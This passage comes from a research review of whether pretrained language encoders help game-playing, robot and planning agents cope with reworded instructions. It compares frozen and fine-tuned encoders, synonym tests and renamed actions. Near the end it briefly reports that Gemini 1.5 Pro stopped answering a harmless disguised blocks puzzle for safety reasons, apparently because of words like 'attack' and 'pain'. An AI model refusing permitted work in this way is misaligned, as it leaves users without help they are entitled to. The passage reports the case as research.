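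Gu and colleagues then removed the text encoders, leaving the agent only hashes. The average fell from 0.36 to 0.21. Scores dropped from 51.2 to 4.1 on Zork I and from 25.7 to 1.9 on Inhumane, but hardly changed on Detective (288.8 to 281.3). An agent given an exact hash of the simulator's hidden state averaged about the same, 0.22. Yet Yao and colleagues' hashed agent had averaged 0.34 on the same six games.

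The difference lies in how much of the game state each hash covers. Yao and colleagues hashed the game's latest message, the inventory and the room description separately, so two situations with the same inventory still shared part of their representation. A hash of the complete state changes entirely even if the only change is that someone opened a window. In a game with 20 room descriptions and 30 possible inventories, an agent with separate hashes has 50 vectors to learn about. An agent with one hash per combination may have 600, and nothing it learns about one helps with the others.

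Gu and colleagues conclude that language matters when there are many possible observations and actions, because the agent can apply what it has learned from one text to similar texts. Handling reworded text requires a stronger kind of understanding. The encoders were gated recurrent units (GRUs), small networks that process text one token at a time, and they learned during play. Such a network can learn that two inventories are alike because both contain the words "brass lantern", but it has had no opportunity to learn that a lantern is a kind of lamp.

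### Predicting the missing action

If game rewards alone do not teach an agent much about language, an additional training task might. Yao and colleagues proposed inverse dynamics, which requires the network to work out what the agent did between two observations. Microsoft Research gives an example: if a player first stands at the foot of a tree and then sits on a large branch, the action was probably "climb tree". With f as the observation encoder, the extra loss is

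L = −log P(a | f(o), f(o′)),

which is small when the network gives the true action a high probability. A further term requires it to reconstruct each action's text from that action's own vector. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting places where its predictions are still poor.

Yao and colleagues wanted to prevent training on rewards alone from making the meaning of texts "degenerate" and overfitting the encoder's vectors to one game's Q-values. But their encoder had not been pretrained, so it had no earlier knowledge of words to lose.

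The agent with inverse dynamics had an average final score of 0.23, between those of the ordinary and hashed agents. The clearest gain was in its best episodes on Zork I, which reached 54, 94 and 113 points in the three runs, while no run of any other agent got beyond 55. Microsoft Research reports that the agent got through a maze of near-identical passages and up into a treasure room.

A transfer test shows more clearly what the encoders had learned. Yao and colleagues froze the encoders trained on Zork I and retrained the rest of the network on Zork III for 10,000 steps. The version with inverse dynamics scored about 1 point out of 7, which is low but better than the 0.4 scored by agents trained from scratch on Zork III for ten times as long. Hashed vectors scored about 0.3, and the encoder from the ordinary DRRN scored lower still. Training on one game's rewards had apparently made the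 DRRN encoder's representation less useful for a similar game than random numbers.

The exploration bonus makes this result harder to interpret, because an agent that explores further into Zork I also trains its encoder on more varied text. Later work used inverse dynamics mainly for exploration. *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games* (Tuyls, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that retraces promising routes by imitating its own past episodes, then switches to an exploring policy with an inverse dynamics bonus. It averaged 103 points on Zork I, compared with 44 for the best earlier agent they compared it with. Higher scores after adding inverse dynamics are therefore weak evidence of better language understanding.

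### Pretrained encoders and unfamiliar objects

Pretraining is a more direct way to give an agent knowledge of words. *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gruppi, Dan and colleagues, 2025) compared several encoders in otherwise identical DRRN-like agents. One encoder used hashes. Another combined a GRU with GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors that gives each word the same vector in every context. The others used pretrained transformers, mainly ALBERT and RoBERTa, two 2019 variants of BERT.

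Besides Jericho, they used TextWorld Commonsense, a collection of computer-generated games about tidying a house. Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*. An agent must put each object where people would expect to find it. In one game, dirty gray underpants belong in the washing machine, not in the clothes drier or on the shelf, work table or bench. Easy games have one object, medium games two or three, and hard games six or seven, sometimes spread over two rooms.

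Murugesan and colleagues used two-thirds of the objects in the training games and one set of test games, and kept the remaining third for a second test set. The table gives normalised scores (maximum 1), first on new games with familiar objects and then on games with unfamiliar ones. All the transformers are frozen. The last row is BiKE + CBR, a baseline agent that reuses experience from similar past situations, from *Case-based Reasoning for Better Generalization in Textual Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

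| Encoder or agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 0.31 → 0.19 | 0.58 → 0.15 | 0.22 → 0.09 |
| GloVe | 0.83 → 0.50 | 0.58 → 0.43 | 0.35 → 0.26 |
| ALBERT | 0.96 → 0.64 | 0.66 → 0.65 | 0.41 → 0.16 |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.70 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.19 |
| MPNet | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.66 → 0.58 | 0.36 → 0.14 |
| XLNet | 1.00 → 0.64 | 0.65 → 0.42 | 0.37 → 0.17 |
| BiKE + CBR | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.42 → 0.40 |

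The main text of the paper features the medium games, where the case for pretraining looks strong. The hashed agent matches GloVe on familiar objects but loses 43 points on new ones, while frozen ALBERT loses only one point. The hashed agent probably succeeds on familiar objects because an object's proper place doesn't depend on the rest of the scene. It can remember that putting a particular pair of underpants in the washing machine earned a point and reuse that action string in another game. It can't do this with a new object, because the action string is new too.

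ALBERT is less steady on the other levels. On easy games it loses 32 points while RoBERTa loses only 4, but RoBERTa loses 17 on medium games. On hard games, all four frozen transformers fall to between 0.14 and 0.19, below GloVe's 0.26. A frozen pretrained encoder therefore often helps with new objects, but which one helps, and by how much, depends on the level. BiKE + CBR is the most consistent agent in the table, so how an agent stores and reuses experience may matter as much as its word vectors.

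These tests also measure whether an agent knows where unfamiliar objects belong, which is different from robustness to rewording. An agent that has learned to put a cap on the hat rack must know something about umbrellas to choose the umbrella stand, and tolerance for synonyms does not supply that knowledge. Murugesan and colleagues found that the source of the word vectors can make a large difference. They replaced GloVe with Numberbatch, whose vectors draw on ordinary text and on ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as where apples are usually found. On medium games with unfamiliar objects, a simple agent's average score rose from 0.52 to 0.80. On easy and hard games it rose by only two points.

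### Fine-tuning on game rewards

Gruppi and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of ALBERT and RoBERTa using the game rewards, which they describe as the usual practice for text-game agents. This may overstate how common it was, since *An Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Text-based Games* (2022) describes agents that used BERT with part of the encoder frozen.

The fine-tuned agents performed much worse, even on the original wording of the games they had trained on. The scores below are averages over the last 100 episodes for five of the 12 Jericho games in the comparison.

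| Game | ALBERT, frozen | ALBERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, frozen | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 28.6 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 3.9 | 24.0 |
| Detective | 159.1 | 58.7 | 290.0 | 57.9 | 99.5 |
| Enchanter | 18.3 | 9.2 | 20.0 | 8.6 | 18.0 |
| Pentari | 27.9 | 17.3 | 27.3 | 22.0 | 25.0 |
| Ludicorp | 12.6 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 12.8 | 13.0 |

Frozen RoBERTa beat fine-tuned RoBERTa on 11 of the 12 games. Gruppi and colleagues attribute this to semantic degeneration, in which the encoder adapts to one game's words and rewards and loses the relations between meanings that it learned in pretraining. They add that the encoder keeps changing while the rest of the network learns from its output, so the same observation produces a different vector later in training.

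The hash column makes it doubtful that lost meaning is the main cause. Hashed vectors contain no word relations, yet the hashed agent also beat fine-tuned RoBERTa on 11 games, though by a negligible margin on Zork III. If fine-tuning had merely erased what the encoder knew about words, the fine-tuned agent should have done about as well as the hashed one. Something else must have held it back, and a likely reason is that its vectors kept changing. Yao and colleagues had already suggested that fixed representations might make Q-values easier to learn.

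Research on ordinary text classification supports this reading. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) reports that when fine-tuning fails, the network forgets some of its pretraining, mainly in its top layers. But the failed runs never learned the new task either, and the paper concludes that poor optimisation causes the forgetting, not the other way round. Gruppi and colleagues took their training settings from earlier text-game papers, including one by Yao and colleagues that used small GRUs as encoders, so the settings may not suit a large transformer.

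Another comparison in the paper supports the same conclusion. It uses CALM, an agent in which a GPT-2 model trained on transcripts of human play proposes actions and a DRRN chooses among them. On Zork I, the standard DRRN, which learns its encoder from game rewards, scored 25.8. A version with a frozen pretrained encoder scored 26.0, and one with a fine-tuned pretrained encoder scored 14.4. On Detective, the standard and frozen versions both scored 290, and the fine-tuned one scored 123. The frozen encoder did clearly better than the standard one on some other games, such as Enchanter, where it scored 8.8 and the standard version scored 0. Still, learning an encoder from rewards did not prevent good play on Zork I or Detective, so the problem seems specific to how these transformers were fine-tuned.

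Frozen pretrained encoders usually improved scores on the original text only slightly. Frozen RoBERTa beat the hash by about 3 points on Zork I and 2 on Pentari, and scored slightly lower on Ludicorp. The exception was Detective, where it led by 190 points, but the hashed agent of Yao and colleagues had reached 290 on that game with a different training method.

### Playing the same game in other words

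Gruppi and colleagues then reworded the games after training. In one test, a language model called BART paraphrased the text. In the other, software replaced words with related ones from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. According to the paper's appendix, the changes covered actions and inventories as well as observations.

Frozen RoBERTa kept roughly its original score under both kinds of change, on the medium household games and on Zork I. The fine-tuned version lost points, and the hashed agent scored nothing on the reworded Zork I. The hashed agent's failure was almost inevitable, because hashing gives any altered string an unrelated vector. Frozen RoBERTa's result is the best evidence in these studies that pretrained knowledge protects an agent against new wording, since the tasks stayed the same and only the text changed.

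The test's results for fine-tuning are harder to interpret. The fine-tuned agent averaged only 3.9 points out of 350 on Zork I with the original wording, so it had almost no skill to lose. A fair comparison would need a frozen and a fine-tuned agent that play the original game equally well. The new-object results don't help, because the paper reports no scores there for fine-tuned transformers.

The rewordings may also have changed the meaning of the texts. WordNet supplied hypernyms as well as synonyms, so some replacements may have turned a specific object into a vague one, and the paper reports no human check that the new texts still described the same situation. The number of runs is also small and somewhat unclear. The main text reports five runs of 100 episodes for the household games, but according to the appendix, all experiments had three runs and training lasted 500 episodes. Both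 encoders are small by current standards. Language models that choose the actions themselves are a separate case, though Kim and colleagues found that they too succeed less often when goals are paraphrased.

To illustrate semantic degeneration, Gruppi and colleagues plotted RoBERTa's vectors for about a dozen words and phrases before and after fine-tuning on Zork I. "Bloody axe" moved towards "kitchen", which they attribute to the two terms occurring close together in a rewarded part of the game. "Egg" and "nest", which also occur together in a rewarded sequence, moved away from "chicken", which does not appear in the game.

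The plot used t-SNE, a method that reduces vectors with hundreds of dimensions to two so they can be plotted. It is designed to keep close neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so a shift in the plot may exaggerate or hide the real one. The paper gives no distances between the original vectors, and it doesn't test whether the words that moved are the ones that cause failures when reworded. An association between "bloody axe" and "kitchen" could help an agent in Zork I without making it worse at recognising a synonym for "axe".

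## How far do pretrained encoders carry instruction followers to new wordings?

Unlike a text-game player, an agent that works from camera images receives words only in its instruction, so any tolerance for synonyms must come from how it processes that instruction. Starting in 2019, several groups took the instruction encoder from a model pretrained on ordinary text, trained the rest of the agent on a limited set of instructions, and tested it on new wordings.

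### The first synonym tests

In *ACTRCE*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of the experiment in rooms from the video game Doom, with instructions such as "Go to the green torch". A frozen sentence encoder called InferLite turned each instruction into a vector. When they replaced one word per instruction with a synonym, the agent succeeded in 66% of episodes if the original instruction was in its training set and 62% if it was not.

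They also trained an agent that received only an arbitrary label for each instruction. It learned single instructions as quickly as the agents with language, as the one-string argument predicts. On combined instructions ("A and B") it reached only 24%, because the labels don't show when two combinations share a part.

Hill and colleagues tested the idea in a more realistic 3D room. Frozen BERT did best with synonyms on their "Find a flag" task, described earlier, but their published word list raises doubts about how well that test measures understanding of synonyms. More than 20 of the 80 replacement nouns were also training names for other objects. For example, "pen" and "pencil" replaced each other. An agent could pass some of these trials by going to whatever most resembled the object it already associated with the word. Other pairs were hardly synonyms, such as "flute" for a vase and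 "flower" for a switch.

### Putting a cup on the box

Their second task is a better test because none of its replacement nouns had occurred in training. Each episode starts with a bed, a tray and three movable objects in random positions. The instruction is a sentence like "Put a mug on the tray", which a well-trained agent needs about 50 actions to carry out. If the agent puts down the wrong object or chooses the wrong surface, the episode ends without a reward. Choosing an object and a surface at random succeeds one time in six.

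The training instructions used only 19 different words. The tests replaced the object noun, the place noun or both, so that the example became "Put a cup on the box". A final test used instructions that people typed freely.

| Encoder | Training wording | New object noun | New place noun | Both new | Typed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, averaged | 99% | 59% | 22% | 15% | 39% |
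| WordPiece transformer, from scratch | 98% | 30% | 24% | 10% | 42% |
| The same, with typo noise | 97% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT's input vectors, without context | 99% | 57% | 47% | 36% | 55% |
| Full BERT, frozen, averaged | 99% | 94% | 74% | 57% | 49% |
| Full BERT with cross-modal attention | 99% | 93% | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| The same, with typo noise | 98% | 88% | 79% | 70% | 70% |

WordPiece is BERT's system of subword tokens. Cross-modal attention is an extra trainable layer that combines each word's vector with information from the camera image. Typo noise consists of misspellings deliberately added during training.

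Agents performed almost perfectly on the training wording with every encoder, including the one with random vectors, but their scores differed widely on unfamiliar nouns. Scores were especially low when the noun for the place was new. An agent that recognised the mug and guessed between bed and tray would succeed about half the time, but the two agents with neither pretraining nor typo noise succeeded only 22% and 24% of the time. The unknown noun must therefore have done more than make them guess. It may have consistently sent them to the wrong surface, or stopped them from putting anything down.

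Hill and colleagues conclude that pretrained vectors for separate words support some transfer between similar words, but that transfer between equivalent phrases requires an encoder that uses the context of the whole sentence. Full BERT's large advantage over BERT's input vectors alone supports this. The context-free encoder might have done worse because its trainable attention layer overfitted to the template sentences, but full BERT with a similar layer still scored 56% when both nouns were new, compared with 36% for the context-free encoder.

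The evidence that context matters most for longer changes is weaker. Hill and colleagues write that the benefit of full BERT over word vectors was greatest when both nouns changed. But in their scores for the averaged version, the benefit was smallest in that case, at 21 points, compared with 37 for a new object noun and 27 for a new place noun. Only the version with typo noise benefited most when both nouns changed, and the margin was small.

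Replacing both nouns could also cause more failures than the results for each noun alone would predict. If the two nouns caused failures independently, averaged BERT should have succeeded in about 0.94 × 0.74 / 0.99, or 70%, of the episodes with both replaced, but it succeeded in 57%. Averaging may be part of the reason, since each replaced word moves the average vector further from its position in training. For the agent with typo noise, the same calculation gives 71%, close to its actual score of 70%.

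Some failures were probably unavoidable. The reworded instructions replaced "helicopter" with "airplane", but the environment also contained a plane. In a room with both objects, an agent that knew English well would pick up the plane and fail.

### Typing errors as training data

To collect the typed instructions, the researchers showed people a room with one red object and one white one, and had them ask somebody to put the red object on the white one without mentioning colours. Their sentences contained 180 different words and included "Keep the cup in atub" and "place the rail on tthe bed". Some people also called the train a tractor, so this test mixes rewording with misspellings and misidentified objects.

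Pretraining alone did not handle the mixture well. Averaged BERT succeeded in 49% of episodes, compared with 56% for a WordPiece transformer trained with typos but without pretraining. Splitting words into pieces helped a little by itself. Without typo noise, the transformer scored 42% with word pieces and 36% with whole words. An encoder that uses pieces can find "toy" and "vehicle" inside "toyvehicle", which a word-level encoder treats as one unknown word.

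To simulate typos during training, software gave each character a 1% chance of being replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. "Put a mug on the tray" has 16 letters, so about 15% of its appearances would contain a wrong letter. With this change, the score of the agent with cross-modal attention rose from 43% to 70% on the typed instructions.

It also rose from 47% to 70% when both nouns were synonyms, although that test contained no typing errors. The noise apparently worked as regularisation, discouraging the network from fitting its training data too closely. An instruction without noise always produces the same text vectors, so the policy can depend on any quirk in them. Noise varies the vectors while the rewarded behaviour stays the same, so the agent loses some reward if a decision boundary passes very close to the training instruction, as in the earlier "cooktop" example.

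Adding noise didn't always help. When only the object noun was replaced, the agent with noise scored 88%, compared with 93% for the agent without it. The cross-modal layer did worse than plain averaging on every test of new wording until the researchers added noise, which suggests that extra trainable layers can overfit even when BERT is frozen.

People who followed other people's typed instructions succeeded in 69% of episodes, about as often as the best agent. This comparison doesn't fully support Hill and colleagues' inference that the agent must be nearly perfect on every episode in which it has a reasonable chance, because the agent and the testers could have failed on different episodes. The five testers also played only twenty episodes, and some of their failures came from the game controls or from objects that looked alike. Still, the similar scores show that many instructions were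 unclear, so 100% would be the wrong standard.

### A robot arm and sixteen languages

Hill's agent learned from template sentences through reinforcement learning. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, tested a pretrained encoder in a policy that learned by imitating people, using human-written sentences. Their simulated robot arm stood at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, three buttons and one loose block.

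Operators had steered the arm around this scene for about seven hours without a set task. The researchers cut the recordings into clips of one to two seconds and used the last frame of each as a picture of the goal. Annotators watched about 10,000 clips and wrote, for each, an instruction that would lead from the first frame to the last. The network mapped pictures and sentences to the same kind of goal vector, so it could learn most of its motor skills from clips without text, and less than 1% of the data needed a written instruction.

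One version of the policy learned its word vectors from these sentences. The other used the Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder, a frozen network pretrained on text in many languages. The researchers tested both on 18 tasks, then created 14,609 new instructions by replacing words with synonyms absent from training. For example, "drag the block from the shelf" became "retrieve the brick from the cupboard". Finally, they translated the original and reworded instructions into 16 languages with Google Translate, which produced about 240,000 instructions.

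| Test instructions | Language learned from scratch | Pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 68.6% | 74.1% |
| Unseen synonyms | 37.6% | 60.2% |
| 16 other languages | 27.9% | 56.0% |

If the camera-based scores in the first row are the right baseline, synonyms lowered the first policy's score by 31 points and the second's by 14. Most of the ordinary instructions (74.3%) also occurred in the training data. Annotators had described the robot's behaviour in many different ways, but the first policy evidently learned little from that variety about words that none of them had used.

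The score of 27.9% for foreign languages probably doesn't reflect understanding, because a policy that had learned its language from English sentences could hardly follow instructions in Mandarin. According to Lynch and Sermanet, it fell back on the most likely actions from the recordings, which sometimes completed the task by accident. Its score on synonyms was only about 10 points higher, so perhaps little of that score reflects understanding either. The scene also helped, because "pick up the brick" can only refer to the block when nothing else is loose. Some of the pretrained policy's successes may have the same explanation, although its lead of 28 points across the other languages is too large to be accidental.

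Lynch and Sermanet state that the encoder only adds ways to request the same fixed set of behaviours. A policy that can open a drawer will respond to more sentences about opening it, but it will not learn to unscrew the handle. The pretrained policy also had an advantage in the comparison that was unrelated to pretraining, because its encoder supplied 512 numbers per sentence while the other policy learned eight per word piece.

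### A frozen language model inside the policy

In *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) made a language model the core of the policy rather than using a sentence encoder, which produces its vector before the agent acts. Their system, LLaRP, feeds the instruction and the sequence of camera images into LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. One small network converts image features into vectors of the size LLaMA accepts, and another turns LLaMA's output into a choice among 70 skills, such as picking up an apple or going to the left counter. Reinforcement learning trains only these two networks and leaves LLaMA frozen.

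The agent trained on 150,000 household instructions. Each type of goal had 11 phrasings, which varied in verbs and sentence structure, but every object had only one name. The researchers tested the agent in new houses on instructions that expressed familiar goals in new ways. They report an average success rate of 38% on these tests of "paraphrastic robustness". An otherwise similar network without pretraining scored 16%, and an agent that used the language model Flan-T5 only to encode the instruction scored 23%.

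The average hides enormous differences between the kinds of change. The table also includes ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which was not trained on the tasks and received only a text prompt and written feedback, with no images.

| Test | Example | LLaRP | From scratch | Flan-T5 encoder | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording, new houses | Find an apple and put it away in the fridge | 96% | 90% | 95% | 52% |
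| Rephrasing | In the fridge, stow an apple | 92% | 59% | 85% | 58% |
| Situation | I am hungry for something sweet and healthy | 34% | 4% | 15% | 10% |
| Irrelevant sentence | There is a pear on the counter | 32% | 13% | 5% | 11% |
| Description of the object | the round red fruit | 26% | 3% | 6% | 24% |
| Description of the place | to the right of the kitchen counter | 8% | 3% | 4% | 0% |

Rephrasing comes closest to what users would call saying the same thing in other words. It changed verbs and word order but kept the objects' names. LLaRP lost only 4 points, the Flan-T5 agent lost 10, and the agent without pretraining lost 31. Eleven phrasings per goal were therefore not enough for the agent without pretraining to handle a new one well, whereas pretraining removed most of the loss.

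Descriptions of objects were far harder. LLaRP fell to 26%, and its common failures included wandering about when asked for a "yellow round fruit" (a lemon). Training with only one name per object may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT had not been trained on those names. ChatGPT lost nothing from rephrasing, but it too lost more than half of its successes when descriptions replaced the names.

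The remaining tests required more than knowledge of words. No training instruction had described a place by its position, and an agent must know the layout of that house to work out what "to the right of the kitchen counter" refers to. Adding an irrelevant sentence doesn't change the task, but the agent has to decide which object to move. The low average is therefore poor evidence that LLaRP failed to recognise paraphrases in the narrower sense used here.

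A larger model, LLaMA-13B, raised success from 26% to 31% on object descriptions and from 34% to 41% on situations, though in a single training run.

Freezing the encoder did not always help. When Szot and colleagues gave frozen LLaMA vectors to a small recurrent network instead of using LLaMA as the policy's core, the agent completed only 31% of its training tasks. They suggest that LLaMA, which was trained to predict the next word, encodes whole sentences poorly. Their Flan-T5 agent learned only the easy instructions with a frozen encoder, so they fine-tuned the encoder, and the agent still scored 85% on rephrased instructions. The overfitting that Hill and colleagues feared may be less likely with 150,000 training instructions than with templates that use only 19 words.

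### Different people describing the same action

Templates and automatic substitutions are easy to control, but they may not resemble the differences in wording between real users. ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated rooms, is a more natural test because about three annotators independently described each recorded demonstration. In *Improving the Robustness to Variations of Objects and Instructions*, Shinoda, Takezawa and colleagues (2021) used ALFRED to count how often an agent succeeded with one annotator's instruction but failed with another's.

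The researchers compared a system that first converts each instruction into symbols against two policies that process the instruction and images directly. The system converts instructions using RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned to choose one of eight actions and one of 81 objects or places. For example, it converts "Pick up the knife on the counter" into the action *PickupObject* with the argument *knife*, then looks for a detected object with that label.

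For picking things up in unfamiliar rooms, the counts were as follows.

| System | All wordings succeed | Only some succeed | None succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence baseline | 42 | 21 | 281 |
| MOCA, a stronger direct policy | 155 | 84 | 103 |
| Symbols from RoBERTa | 182 | 36 | 122 |

Among the demonstrations that a system could complete with at least one wording, success depended on the wording in a third for the baseline, 35% for MOCA and 17% for the symbolic system. The symbolic system's share fell to about 5% when the researchers gave it the correct symbols instead of RoBERTa's predictions, so most of its inconsistency came from converting sentences into symbols incorrectly.

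Symbols can also make a system more fragile. In familiar rooms, the baseline completed all 29 demonstrations of switching something on, whatever the wording, while the symbolic system failed with some wordings in 12 of them. RoBERTa identified the correct object in only 77% of these instructions, and a wrong label makes the rest of the system search for the wrong object. The study can't show how much pretraining contributed, because the symbolic system also had an object detector that the baseline lacked. The researchers also told the symbolic system which step of the task it was on, which removes one difficulty of following instructions in practice.

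### Missing comparisons

None of these studies made a fair comparison between a frozen encoder and a fine-tuned one on new wordings. Hill and colleagues never fine-tuned BERT and left for future work other ways of transferring its knowledge. Szot and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned Flan-T5 only by how well the agent learned its training instructions. They also fine-tuned all of LLaRP, which then scored 30% on training instructions and 5% on rephrased ones. But they could train it for only 15 million steps, compared with 200 million for the frozen version, and they suggest that longer training might have helped.

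It is also unclear which kinds of words cause the most failures when replaced. In their controlled tests, Hill and colleagues replaced nouns and kept the verb "put". The rephrasing test for LLaRP replaced verbs and kept the nouns, so it provides little evidence about whether the agent would accept "couch" for "sofa". Lynch and Sermanet replaced both kinds of word but reported one combined score.

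All the experiments took place in simulation, and Hill and colleagues warned that identifying and handling real objects would probably be much harder. Their basic idea has also helped newer robot policies, at least in simulation. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that one policy's success on reworded instructions rose from 46.8% to 70.9% when a frozen T5 encoder replaced its original instruction input and its action generator learned to use T5's output. Adding T5 while keeping the original instruction input raised success only to 47.3%.

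The early studies measured success after changing the encoder or the sentence, but they did not replace the reworded instruction's internal vector with the original's midway through a failed attempt. Such a test could show whether the agent failed because its encoder represented the new word badly or because its policy acted wrongly on a good vector.

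## Which changes of name can a language model absorb when it acts in a text world?

In most of the agents described so far, a pretrained model processed the text and newly trained parts chose the action. When the whole task is text, a language model can choose the action itself, because it can assign a probability to a command such as "go forward". Its knowledge of words could then help with the names of actions as well as objects. However, one such agent failed on ordinary synonyms, even though it handled invented words almost perfectly.

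### Training Flan-T5 to act

Carta and colleagues trained their grid-world agent with a method called GLAM (Grounded Language Models). The agent's policy is the 780-million-parameter version of Flan-T5. The environment, BabyAI-Text, puts the agent in a room with eight irrelevant objects and gives it six commands: "turn left", "turn right", "go forward", "pick up", "drop" and "toggle". In one example, the goal is "go to the green ball" and the observation includes "You see a green ball 3 steps forward", so the model should give "go forward" the highest probability.

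Training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. An extra output of the network estimates how much reward the agent can expect from the current prompt. PPO makes a command's tokens more probable if the action turns out better than this estimate, and less probable if it turns out worse. To keep each update small, the training objective gives no further benefit for changing an action's probability once it has moved about 20% from its old value. The agent receives a reward only when it finishes a task. The reward is 1 − 0.9N/H, where N is the number of steps it took and H is the maximum allowed.

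Pretraining made the agent learn much faster. The agent passed 80% success after 250,000 steps, while a similar network that kept only Flan-T5's pretrained word embeddings was still below 20% after 1.5 million.

### New names for objects and for actions

Carta and colleagues then changed the vocabulary and tested the agent without further training. The first four rows below are averages over a mix of tasks, and the last three cover only "go to" tasks.

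| Change of name | Flan-T5 before training | Trained agent | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 89% | 15% |
| New nouns, such as "chair" for "key" | 9% | 87% | 15% |
| Invented nouns and colours | 11% | 88% | 15% |
| Synonyms for the commands | 2% | 12% | 15% |
| None ("go to" tasks) | 27% | 81% | 30% |
| Commands in French | 26% | 15% | 30% |
| Everything in French | 3% | 2% | 30% |

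The paper's main text reports a 13% drop for invented words, which does not match the 88% in its results table. In a separate comparison on "go to" tasks, performance fell from 82% to 74%, so invented words may reduce performance slightly.

New object names were easy because the renaming was consistent and no command contains an object's name, so the correct output doesn't change. The agent only has to find the goal's string in the observation and use the location printed next to it. The test was also unlikely to reveal the loss of everyday knowledge about keys, because the agent had not learned to unlock doors reliably even with the usual names.

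Renamed commands are harder to absorb. The prompt lists them but doesn't explain what they do, so only the meaning of the words connects "move ahead" to the old "go forward". Flan-T5 had the necessary knowledge, since Carta and colleagues kept a synonym only if the model, when asked, answered that it meant the same as the original command. The trained agent still did no better than chance with the new commands. Carta and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the vocabulary of the actions.

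How the model scores commands may have contributed. A command's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so short and common strings tend to start with higher scores. If "take" scored −3 and "move ahead" −6, the agent would choose "take" about 20 times as often (e³ ≈ 20). Training can correct this bias for the six original strings, but not for replacements the agent has never used.

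Carta and colleagues interpret the rise from 2% to 12% as a sign that training on some words also improves the use of their synonyms. This is weak evidence, because random actions succeed 15% of the time and the 12% has a margin of error of 12 points. With French commands, training lowered success from 26% to 15%. In a fully French environment, success was so far below chance that the agent must have kept choosing useless actions.

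Further training can override a word's usual meaning. When Carta and colleagues trained a language model in a version of the text world where "turn left" turned the agent right and vice versa, it performed worse at first but then learned about as fast as usual.

### The same information in another layout

An agent can also come to depend on how its prompt is arranged. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* tests this with four layouts that contain the same information. The first lists the possible commands, the goal, the observation and the inventory on separate lines. The second changes their order, the third puts them in XML-like tags, and the fourth writes them as ordinary prose.

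The household-game agents mentioned earlier, whose success dropped by around 30% when the layout changed, were two sizes of Flan-T5 trained with PPO on the first layout. The drop came with the prose layout, which changes some wording as well as the arrangement, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. But in BabyAI-Text, the tagged layout, which mainly adds markers around the same information, caused a similar drop.

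Training on all four layouts made success more even, but it didn't match the highest success from training on one layout. After this training, success on a fifth layout that no agent had seen was 77% for the smaller Flan-T5, 80% for the larger one and 66% for GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Even this left the smallest model's internal vectors for different layouts of the same situation about as far apart as before, with an average similarity of 0.371. An agent can therefore succeed in several layouts without representing them alike, perhaps because it learns separately how to respond to each. (A contrastive loss, an added training objective, did bring the vectors together.)

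The researchers also calculated saliency scores, which estimate how much each part of the prompt contributes to the probability of the chosen command. After training on the first layout, the goal contributed more than the list of commands when the prompt used that layout, but the emphasis shifted to different parts when it used the other layouts. An agent that had learned to find information by its position would produce this pattern, but saliency scores alone can't show that the shift caused the failures.

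Training also did little to improve the model's performance outside the game. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same household tasks rose from 48.7% to 49.0%. This supports the paper's claim that training on one layout changes the model only superficially.

### Planning problems with disguised names

Planning puzzles avoid both complications, because researchers can test models that had no training on the task and explain every name in the prompt. In Blocksworld, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark of planning problems, includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. The actions become "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast", and a block that sits on another block "craves" it. The prompt gives all the rules in these words. For example, the planner can attack an object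 only if "province", "planet" and "harmony" hold, and attacking it makes "pain" true.

After renaming, the plan "unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on C" becomes "feast C from A, succumb C, attack A, overcome A from C". If ρ is the renaming and a₁, …, a_L is a valid plan for the original problem, then ρ(a₁), …, ρ(a_L) is a valid plan for the renamed one, because the conditions and effects still correspond. An ideal planner would therefore do equally well on both versions.

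*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) disguises the names in planning problems to test whether a model reasons abstractly or relies on what the names usually mean. Deceptive disguises replace the names with unrelated real words, while random disguises use strings of letters and digits. Early models did poorly with both. When asked for the shortest plan, GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems with deceptive names and 3 with random ones, and an instruction-tuned version solved 8 and 4.

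A misleading name sometimes causes a failure before planning begins. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reproduces a response to Mystery Blocksworld from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that ended for safety reasons, with a "medium" probability of dangerous content. Words such as "attack" and "pain" probably triggered this.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open language model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced by meaningless tokens. It solved 67.5% with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three-quarters and 40% with all of them. Forty problems are too few to distinguish neighbouring steps, but the overall loss of 27.5 points is substantial. With names replaced, the model produced more malformed or impossible actions, but it never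 refused to answer. The checking program rejected any plan containing a name that had been replaced, so a model that understood the rules but wrote "stack" by mistake would have failed.

### Which false names do the most harm

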